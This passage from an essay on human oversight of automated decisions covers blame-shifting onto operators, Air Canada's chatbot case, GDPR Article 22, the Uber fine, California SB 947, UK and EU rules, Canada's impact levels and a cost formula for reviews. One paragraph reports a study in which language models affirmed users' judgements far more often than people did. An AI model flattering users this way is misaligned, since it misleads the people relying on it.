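In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the people behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers reported that human error was mainly to blame. But the plant's managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe,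 and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish does not deny it, but she objects that the public account focused on them and overlooked the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. She relies on press coverage and official reports of a few well-known accidents, so her work shows how blame can shift but not how often this happens.

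A more recent example is a fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018, which Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct from the official investigation. An Uber test car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. After 19 minutes, it detected a woman crossing the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. It misclassified her for most of the remaining time and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before hitting her. The driver had been looking down for several seconds, allegedly at her phone.

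The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way. That seems too strong, because Uber reached a settlement with the victim's relatives, and the US National Transportation Safety Board publicly criticised its safety culture. In Bovens's terms, Uber faced a forum that questioned and judged it, though the board could not punish it. Still, the only person convicted was the driver, who had a fifth of a second's warning. She was at fault for not paying attention, but Uber had given her a job in which inattention was likely.

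Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human oversight into five categories, only one of which concerns the overseer herself. All five could have contributed to the wrong refusal at the benefits agency:

| Where oversight failed | What might have happened |
|---|---|
| The machine | The software misread the rent |
| The workflow | The officer had two minutes for each claim |
| The link between person and machine | Her screen showed "330" but not the scanned document |
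| The person | She was tired and trusted the software |
| Outside pressure | The ministry had demanded faster decisions |

An inquiry that starts with the officer's click may go no further than the fourth row. Disciplining her would not change the screen or the two minutes given to the next officer.

### Approving the system in public

Green objects more broadly that promising human oversight helps agencies adopt tools they should not use at all. Agencies can praise the algorithm as better than people while assuring critics that people will correct it. For example, Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm that assessed job seekers, calling it objective and precise. When the public objected, the service described the result as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

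The same ambiguity can help people shift blame after a mistake. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators had done poor work, but the chief's department had chosen the system.

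Green's alternative is "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first stage, an agency has to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the tool is, and Green puts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

- If the decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
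- If it requires little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most or all of the work. Too much human involvement could even make the decisions worse.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm only if careful research shows that it helps them.

If the agency plans to combine people with the algorithm, it also has to show that those people can perform their role. Green suggests testing this in the laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will use the system, and monitoring it after launch.

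In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report, and the agency cannot use the system until it has approval. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's consent.

This would make it harder for leaders to blame their staff, because their own reasons and evidence would already be on record. It would do much less for the woman with the misread rent. The approval came before she applied, and neither stage requires anyone to reopen her file. Green rightly points out that a right to request human review after the event puts the burden on people who may lack the knowledge or means to use it. His proposal could reduce how many people need such a review, but people the system still harms would need another way to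 get a remedy.

The published report might help her indirectly. If the agency had promised in it that officers would see every scanned document, her representative could show that the agency had broken its promise. Public approval may also spread responsibility further, since the agency could answer her complaint by saying that elected representatives had accepted the system. The approving body can judge only what it knows, and Australian ministers approved Robodebt without learning about income averaging.

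### Does more involvement blur responsibility?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that a system cannot offer both clear explanations and clear responsibility, a trade-off they call unavoidable. At one extreme, the software does all its work unseen and a person accepts or rejects the result. It is easy to say what the person did, but hard to say how the software reached its answer. At the other extreme, which they call "involved interaction", the software repeatedly asks the person for information or judgement and continues from the replies. Each question gives some insight into the process, but having so many steps makes it harder to tell whose contribution led to a mistake.

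Several errors can together cause a wrong decision even when no single one was decisive. Suppose an agency's software asks an officer about a claimant's rent, income and household, and refuses the claim if at least two answers count against the claimant. The officer gets all three wrong, and all three count against the claimant. If an investigator corrects any one answer, the other two still produce a refusal.

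But the argument doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. If only two answers had counted against the claimant, correcting either would have reversed the result, and an investigator with a full record could have found this in minutes. The trade-off is also mainly a problem for assigning individual blame. Bovens describes how courts often hold the organisation to account so that they don't have to establish which official did what. The agency can owe the claimant an explanation and her money before anyone knows which answer mattered most.

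Chiodo and colleagues look to British asbestos law for a way to compensate people when it is unclear who caused the harm. Some workers had developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made each employer pay in proportion to its share of the exposure. This rule seems fair to the employers, but it meant that a victim would lose part of the money if one of them had gone out of business. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma the same year, so that a victim could claim the full sum from any liable employer. A wrongly refused claimant should likewise be able to recover the full sum from the agency, which can then argue with its supplier about who pays.

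### A wrong refusal within the limit

The case for aggregate oversight is that the people with the most control over errors should be accountable for them. An officer can change the outcome of one case, but managers control most of the causes of error because they choose the software, the workload and the error limit. Parliament should therefore question the managers if it wants fewer wrong refusals.

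Suppose the agency's limit is an error rate of 2.5 per cent and its measured rate is 2 per cent. The woman whose rent was misread asks why the agency refused her claim, and the manager replies that the system is performing within its limit. That reply may satisfy an auditor, but it does not explain her refusal, because the error rate would be almost the same if the agency had decided her claim correctly.

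The limit arguably increases what the agency owes her. By accepting an error rate of up to 2.5 per cent, its managers accept up to 25,000 wrong decisions a year. They knew that thousands of people would be affected, even if they did not know she would be one of them. Since the agency plans for errors on this scale, it can also plan to explain and correct them.

Several people therefore owe an explanation, but of different things and to different forums:

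| Question | Who should answer | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse my claim? | An official with the power to reopen it | The claimant, and a tribunal if she appeals |
| Why did nobody catch the mistake? | The manager in charge of claims | The ombudsman or an outside auditor |
| Why is an error rate of 2.5 per cent acceptable? | The head of the agency or the minister | Parliament |
| Why did the software misread the rent? | The supplier | The agency, under its contract |

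The agency would have enough staff time to explain individual decisions if its officers stopped approving each claim. If it refuses 300,000 claims, 5 per cent of those claimants ask for an explanation, and each request takes two hours, officers would spend 30,000 hours on explanations, compared with about 83,000 on approving every claim. They would spend longer on people who had a reason to question the result. The agency would still need audits to find mistakes in the claims of people who never ask.

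### Air Canada's chatbot

Organisations sometimes try to place responsibility on the software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, set out elsewhere on the site, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

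In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

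The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned misleading information rather than an official decision. But it shows the benefit of treating the organisation as the actor. Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or why it had made the mistake, though he did need evidence of what it had told him, and he had kept a screenshot.

### Finland's rules for automated decisions

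Finland's constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, and someone who suffers a loss through an unlawful act can seek damages. These rules were difficult to apply to automated decisions because no official had performed the act.

In 2023 Finland passed two linked laws to deal with it. Under *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), which amended the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a final decision without a human checking and approving it. The case must not involve facts that need individual judgement, unless an official has assessed them first. The software must follow rules that officials drew up in advance, so an authority cannot rely on a model that learns its own rules from past cases.

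These conditions add to an authority's ordinary duties. Under the older act, available in English as Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003), an authority must investigate each matter adequately and usually let the person respond before deciding. Vainio, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2022), who prepared the reform for the Ministry of Justice, also proposed that authorities describe their automated procedures, tell people when their case was decided automatically, and use automation only where people have a legal remedy.

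The companion law, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), added a chapter on automation to the act that governs how public bodies manage information. An authority has to document and test an automated process, and make a formal decision before putting it into use. Identifiable officials are therefore responsible for writing the rules, approving the system and monitoring it, and they answer for how they do this even though a computer issues the decisions. Eduskunta, the Finnish parliament, gave authorities 18 months to bring automation already in use into line with some of the new requirements.

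Under these rules, Finnish Customs lets software accept a customs declaration, but if the answer is no, an official normally hears the customer and issues the decision. Customs does not automate penalties. Staff also choose some cases suitable for automation, partly at random and partly by risk, and process them by hand to check the quality of the automated decisions.

The Finnish approach makes it clearer who is responsible than a rule that merely requires a human in the loop. It may still be difficult to hold anyone to account years later, because the official who wrote a faulty rule may have left, or the rule may have been reasonable when she wrote it. Bovens describes organisations as full of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and careful paperwork can only partly prevent this.

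### Records, an owner and old cases

To explain a refusal, the agency needs a record of how it made that decision. The record should include the scanned document, the figures the software read from it, the versions of the software and the rules, the outcome and the reasons. An investigator can then rerun the claim with a rent of 830 instead of 330 and see whether the refusal turns into an approval. Without the version numbers, she might rerun it on newer software that reads the scan correctly, and be unable to explain the refusal. A language model may give a different answer on a rerun, so the agency should also keep the model's original output.

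If an officer approved the decision, the record should include what appeared on her screen and how many claims she had to decide that day. Otherwise the only evidence about her is that she clicked "approve", which makes her easy to blame. Because such detailed records contain private information about claimants and let managers watch their staff closely, the agency should limit who can read them and delete them once the time for appeals and audits has passed.

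The system also needs a named owner who can stop it without asking permission. If she needs the finance director's consent, she too will be blamed for errors she had no power to stop. Stopping everything would leave 4,000 claims undecided each working day, so she should also be able to stop only part of the system. If she suspects a fault that causes wrong refusals, she could hold the 1,200 or so daily refusals for officers to check and let the approvals go ahead. The agency should not judge her by how much money the system saves.

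The officer also depends on other people to tell her that something is wrong. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that good oversight depends on the relationships around the person and the machine, including those among professionals, between professionals and developers, and between professionals and the people their decisions affect. An officer who discusses odd cases with colleagues may learn that they have seen the same fault, and developers who watch officers at work may notice that the screen hides the scan.

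Banks worries that AI systems will weaken these relationships, because officers may consult a confident-sounding machine instead of a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did. That finding is about chatbots that respond to a user's opinion, and may not apply to software that reads rents. But her wider concern applies to the four-weekly pay error, which an officer can keep correcting without anyone fixing the software.

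Once somebody finds a fault of this kind, the agency should have a duty to look for other people the fault affected. Suppose a tribunal rules for a claimant whom the software refused because it was still using last year's income limit. If the agency has recorded which version of the rules was used for each decision, it can list everyone it refused under the old limit who would have qualified under the new one, and reopen their claims without waiting for them to appeal. By comparison, Moffatt's victory got him his money but did not oblige Air Canada to find other customers the chatbot had misled.

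Reopening old cases can be expensive, so a duty to do it gives an agency a reason to prevent faults but also a reason not to look for them. An outside auditor or ombudsman should therefore be able to order the agency to look for them, and the agency should have to report how many affected people it found and how many it paid.

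## How much human involvement does the law require?

Some laws require a person to consider each case before the decision takes effect. An agency that skips this step may break the law even if it records its decisions, explains them and reopens old cases. Other laws let software decide but give people a right to human review if they ask for it. Others require people to supervise the system as a whole. Canada requires more human involvement as the possible harm grows.

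### The EU's ban on purely automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, comes close to requiring per-case approval. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect and refusing a loan usually has a significant one, but recommending a film has neither.

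Software may still decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human review, give their side and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. A benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises automation, since claimants have no contract with it and can't freely refuse consent if they need the money. Finland has such a law.

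The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by adding a person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender had refused the loan.

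The court rejected this argument in three steps:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score for someone's ability to pay.
2. The score had a significant effect. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.
3. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would lose protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

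A score therefore counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a company can't wait for a complaint before complying.

The court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much. Suppose a lender's employees look at every application and refuse 95 out of 100 applicants with low scores. They may be simply following the score, or they may have checked each case and agreed with it. A judge would need to know what else the employees read, how long they took and what they did when an applicant had a good explanation.

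### Uber's €824,990,000 fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case covers 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The AP handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

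The AP found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Toby Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking a needless detour to raise the fare, and accepting a trip without intending to complete it.

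CNIL, France's data protection authority, worked with the AP on the case and summarises the reasoning in *Automated decisions* (2026). The decisions were automated because no person took part in them, and significant because drivers with blocked accounts could not earn money through Uber. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions.

Uber disputes some of the facts, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. The main disagreement is about drivers with low ratings. The AP says software sometimes removed them permanently, while Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) instead reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through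 automated systems alone. That would imply that it once did, but this is weak evidence because the wording is the newspaper's paraphrase. Neither side has published the full decision, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

Even if Uber proves that a person reviewed every permanent deactivation, it still has to defend the temporary ones. A driver locked out for ten minutes loses little, but one locked out for a week may be unable to pay her rent. The courts may have to decide how long a suspension must last before its effect is significant.

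There is a good argument for letting software suspend some accounts at once. If a thief is using a driver's login, waiting for a reviewer could put passengers in danger. A suspicious detour is much less urgent. Uber could let the driver keep working and hold back the disputed part of the fare until a person had looked at the route.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, and says only 126 European drivers lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it does not show how many people the conduct affected. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the fine was about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent.

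Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that the courts had not reached a final decision. The fine may well be reduced. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that companies had overturned or were still contesting close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

Because the AP found no human involvement, the case gives other companies little guidance on how much would be enough. In a March 2025 draft, the AP had proposed requiring reviewers to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when warranted. Under that test, Uber could not have complied by having someone approve each suspension after a few seconds.

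### California's rule for dismissals

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies a similar idea to employees. From 1 July 2027, an employer must not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system to have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

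The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied mainly on the system and that a person corroborated the output. The notice must name a human contact. The employee can then ask for a description of the personal data that the system used.

Corroboration demands more than a quick review because the reviewer has to find support for the decision, but the law lets her look for it in the same data that the system used. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner keeps failing, and the software reports that he packs too few boxes. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find that it matches the software's report. She would learn about the fault if she spoke to the worker or his supervisor, but the law permits, and does not require, her to use witness interviews and managers' evaluations. A stricter earlier version required an independent investigation by a human reviewer, according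 to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026).

Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. This burden of proof makes sense because an employee can rarely see how the employer reached the decision.

Employees can't bring the case themselves, though. Legislators removed workers' right to sue for damages, according to the summaries of the bill's successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation and possible punitive damages.

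Legislators also replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed "deactivation" from the main provisions, though one reference to it remains in the clause on proof. The law therefore probably does not protect ride-hailing drivers whom California treats as independent contractors. A driver in San Francisco may have less protection from automated deactivation than one in Paris.

### Human review on request

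The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation may now usually let software make a significant decision alone. It must give the person information about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from prohibition to safeguards.

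Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22D allows a minister to specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. Until a minister does so, the best guide to the regulator's view is the ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published on 31 March.

The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement happens while the organisation is making a decision. If it is meaningful, the decision isn't solely automated and these rules do not apply. Human intervention happens when someone asks for a person to review a decision that software has already made.

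A law firm's summary by Amanda Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, sets out what the draft requires for involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer must:

- look at the decision before the organisation applies it to the person;
- be able to change the outcome;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

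She must do all this for every decision. Occasional spot checks do not count, because they leave some decisions unchecked. If the imaginary benefits agency sends 100,000 of its 1,000,000 claims to officers for proper review, the other 900,000 are still automated decisions, and the safeguards apply to every significant one. Auditing a sample of them afterwards may be useful, but they would still be automated decisions.

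It can also be unclear what counts as a "decision". According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft guidance excludes software that only applies a rule a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. It includes software that evaluates someone, for example to judge whether they are eligible to rent a home. Benefits software could fit both descriptions, because it applies fixed rules to information about a person. Because a refusal of benefits matters so much, an agency would be unwise to assume that its software falls outside the law.

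Organisations tend to overestimate how much humans are involved in their decisions. Many employers told the regulator that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator often found no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. In a government survey cited in the impact assessment, 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but that figure doesn't measure how well they checked.

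The UK model gives organisations less reason to pretend that a person made the decision. In the EU, a human sign-off that a regulator accepts as genuine can make a prohibited decision lawful. In the UK, the same sign-off only exempts the organisation from the safeguards, so it may be cheaper to admit that software decides and spend the money on proper reviews for people who ask for them.

The weakness of the right to human intervention is that people have to request it. American insurance patients rarely appeal, and a survey by the Dutch AP, described by PPC Land, found that almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in. The draft guidance tries to address this by requiring organisations to explain the actual outcome and what influenced it, rather than repeat a general privacy notice.

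As far as published reports show, the final guidance was not out by mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May. In August, Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reported that the regulator intended to publish the final version that summer. In November, Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

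The regulator is also preparing a statutory code that courts will have to take into account. Mondaq does not expect it to take effect until 2027. The regulator seems unlikely to relax its position on token reviewers. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026), it repeated on 13 November that some human involvement does not necessarily exempt a decision from the rules.

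Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform may remove a post or suspend an account automatically, and the user then has at least six months to complain. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

"Under the supervision of" is weaker than "by". Platforms have a strong reason to use the weaker standard, because users made roughly 165 million challenges between 2024 and early 2026. At five minutes each, these would take 13.75 million hours, or a year's work for about 8,600 people. A platform might let software draft every answer and have each employee supervise thousands a day. The article sets no numerical limit. If someone loses income because of a suspension, they might do better to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to the original decision.

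### Rules for the whole system

The EU's AI Act regulates the system more than the individual decision. It treats many uses of AI in welfare, hiring and credit as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
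- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The supplier of the benefits software would have to provide a screen on which an officer can reverse a refusal, and the agency would have to employ an officer who knows when to do so. Neither article requires the officer to approve every output.

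A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. If each person wrongly accepts 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4 per cent. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the real figure would probably be higher.

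The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, so an organisation can meet the AI Act's requirements and still have to involve a person before making a decision.

Article 14's flexibility is useful because it lets an agency use sampling audits and statistics where these work better than approval. Its requirement on automation bias is less convincing, because in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals who knew that their AI might discriminate followed it as readily as others followed a fair one. The Act also covers only AI, which probably excludes software that just carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging might therefore not have been covered, despite the harm it did.

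German tax law gives more specific instructions. Since 2017, section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to issue assessments entirely by computer if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Section 88(5) lets them use a risk management system to decide which returns need further investigation, on at least four conditions:

1. Random selection must send enough cases to officials for a full examination.
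2. Officials must examine the cases that the system flags.
3. Officials must be able to choose other cases for a full examination.
4. The authority must regularly review whether the system achieves its aims.

The law combines selective review with supervision of the whole system and random checks, which can reveal what the filter misses. Taxpayers can also explain an unusual circumstance in a special field on the return, and an official must then deal with it. This lets them reach a person before the decision, without having to appeal afterwards.

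Section 88(5) does not specify how many random cases are enough. The law also forbids publishing details that could endanger fair and lawful taxation. This stops people from learning how to avoid the filter, but also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the sample is large enough or whether the filter treats groups fairly.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government decides how much human involvement to require by assessing the possible harm. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system. The questions cover matters such as the type of decision, the data and the people affected. The resulting score places the system on one of four levels:

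| Impact level | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The software |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The software |
| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

Departments also have to test systems for bias before launch, monitor their results and tell people how to challenge a decision. The department's most senior official must approve any Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve any Level IV system.

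This reserves reviewers' time for decisions that can do lasting harm. If the benefits agency were Canadian, a small one-off heating grant might fall in Level II and a disability pension in Level III. Software could then refuse the grant, but an officer would have to make the final decision on the pension.

Systems that score just above 50 per cent of the maximum impact score enter Level III, where a person must be involved in every decision, whereas lower levels require no human involvement. Departments that earn at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards, such as consultation and data checks, receive a 15 per cent reduction in their impact score. This reduction would lower a score of 58 per cent to about 49 per cent, which would put the system in Level II.

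The reduction may be fair if the safeguards make harm less likely. But the department answers the questions itself, and it has a reason to answer them in its own favor if the result determines whether it must pay for thousands of hours of human review. The directive requires the department to publish the assessment, which at least lets critics dispute the answers.

### Will the EU change Article 22?

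In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, the article would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of setting out an individual right. Under the proposal, an organisation could also automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

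The new wording would make the exception for contracts much easier to use. Regulators have read "necessary" narrowly and asked whether a less intrusive method would work. A person could make most of these decisions, though slowly, so the exception is currently hard to use.

PPC Land argues that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under this text. Uber could have argued that it needed automatic suspensions to carry out its contracts with drivers. It would presumably still have had to offer human review on request, and the separate finding that it gave drivers too little information would remain.

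On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position. A summary by the Society for Computers & Law (2026) lists changes to the rules on pseudonymised data, scientific research, AI development and data breaches, among others. It does not mention Article 22, but a short summary can leave things out, so it does not show whether the Council accepted, amended or dropped the Commission's wording. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before negotiations can begin. Until the EU passes a final text, the existing Article 22 applies.

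### What the laws assume about reviewers

| Law | The reviewer's task | What the law assumes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, where no exception applies, and SB 947 | Consider each case before the decision | She will notice when the system is wrong |
| UK GDPR and Digital Services Act | Reconsider a case when someone complains | People will complain, and she will be willing to reverse the result |
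| AI Act | Monitor the system and intervene when necessary | Training and good design will let her recognise the moment to intervene |
| German Fiscal Code | Examine random, flagged and chosen cases in full | Her full examination will be more reliable than the automated one |
| Canada's directive | Make the final decision when the stakes are high | She will be most useful where errors do most harm |

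A reviewer who handles complaints has the easiest of these tasks. If a claimant writes that her rent is 830 and the agency recorded 330, the reviewer only has to check one number. An officer who must approve every claim has to find the error without help, among thousands of correct numbers. The British and EU complaint rules therefore require less of reviewers, but they don't help people who never notice the mistake.

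Canada's assumption is attractive but doubtful, because people don't necessarily make serious decisions well. The importance of a choice did not make the students, doctors and recruiters in the experiments accurate, and reviewers seem to do better when they have skill or information that the system lacks. An officer might easily spot a misread rent figure in a small claim but be unable to improve a prediction of someone's health in ten years. The stronger reason to require a person for the most serious decisions may be that somebody should be accountable for them.

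None of these provisions expressly requires an organisation to measure how many wrong decisions its reviewers correct and how many right ones they change to wrong ones. In the earlier example, the benefits agency's officers raised the number of errors from 20,000 to 21,800 a year. They could still satisfy the British regulator's draft test of meaningful involvement if they had enough training, read every file before the decision and had the power to change the outcome.

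## How should the degree of oversight be chosen and changed?

Once an organisation has met its legal minimum, it can choose how much more human involvement to add. The most it can afford is not necessarily the best amount, since the imaginary benefits agency ended up with 1,800 more errors when officers approved every claim. The choice depends mainly on five factors:

- how much harm a wrong decision does;
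- whether anyone can reverse the harm, as the agency can by paying arrears, but a publisher can't once readers have repeated a false quotation;
- how many decisions there are for each available reviewer;
- whether a reviewer who looks at the case can recognise a mistake;
- how well the organisation knows its system's error rate.

The risk of severe or irreversible harm is a reason to check decisions before they take effect, and a high volume of decisions is a reason to check only some of them. If the error rate is unknown, an organisation should start with strict oversight and loosen it later. But extra checking won't help if reviewers can't recognise a mistake, however serious the decision. In that case, the organisation would do better to collect more evidence, narrow what the system may decide, or not use the system.

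Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of oversight, from the least to the most demanding. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they find bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, people and the system together do better than either would alone. An agency that sends unreadable scans to an officer needs only a handover, but if the officer must approve every claim, the agency needs synergy, because otherwise it could have left the decisions to the software.

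### Singapore's two frameworks

In its 2020 framework, Singapore's PDPC advises organisations to rate how likely a decision is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. The higher both ratings are, the stronger the case for involving a person. PDPC also asks them to consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. Nobody could approve high-speed financial trades one at a time, for instance, even if a bad trade could do great damage.

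In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and act through other software. Approving every step would defeat the purpose of an agent, so the authority advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access, then choose checkpoints where a person must approve, such as before high-stakes actions or irreversible ones like permanently deleting data. The authority also recommends regularly checking whether human approval still works.

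Both frameworks help an organisation identify the decisions that need most care, but the benefits agency still has to calculate how many of its 1,000,000 claims to send to officers.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the system has decided a particular claim wrongly. As before, d is the share of wrong decisions that officers correct, and o is the share of right ones that they make wrong. If an officer reviews the claim:

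- she corrects a wrong decision with probability p·d, which avoids a loss L;
- she spoils a right decision with probability (1 − p)·o, which causes a loss M;
- her time costs c, whatever she decides.

The review is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·o·M

Solving for p gives the risk above which the agency should send a claim to an officer:

p > (c + o·M) ÷ (d·L + o·M)

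Suppose every error costs 500, whoever bears it, and five minutes of an officer's time costs 5. With d at 40 per cent and o at 1 per cent, the threshold is 10 ÷ 205, or about 4.9 per cent. The average claim has a 2 per cent chance of error, so it isn't worth reviewing. Even if officers' time cost nothing, the threshold would be about 2.4 per cent, which is still above 2 per cent.

The two losses need not be equal. Suppose a false refusal does 2,000 worth of harm to a claimant who can't pay her rent, and a false approval costs the agency 500. When an officer reviews a refusal, the mistake she might correct is the expensive one, and the mistake she might create is the cheap one. When she reviews an approval, it is the other way round:

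| Decision under review | Loss avoided by a correction (L) | Loss caused by a wrongful override (M) | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
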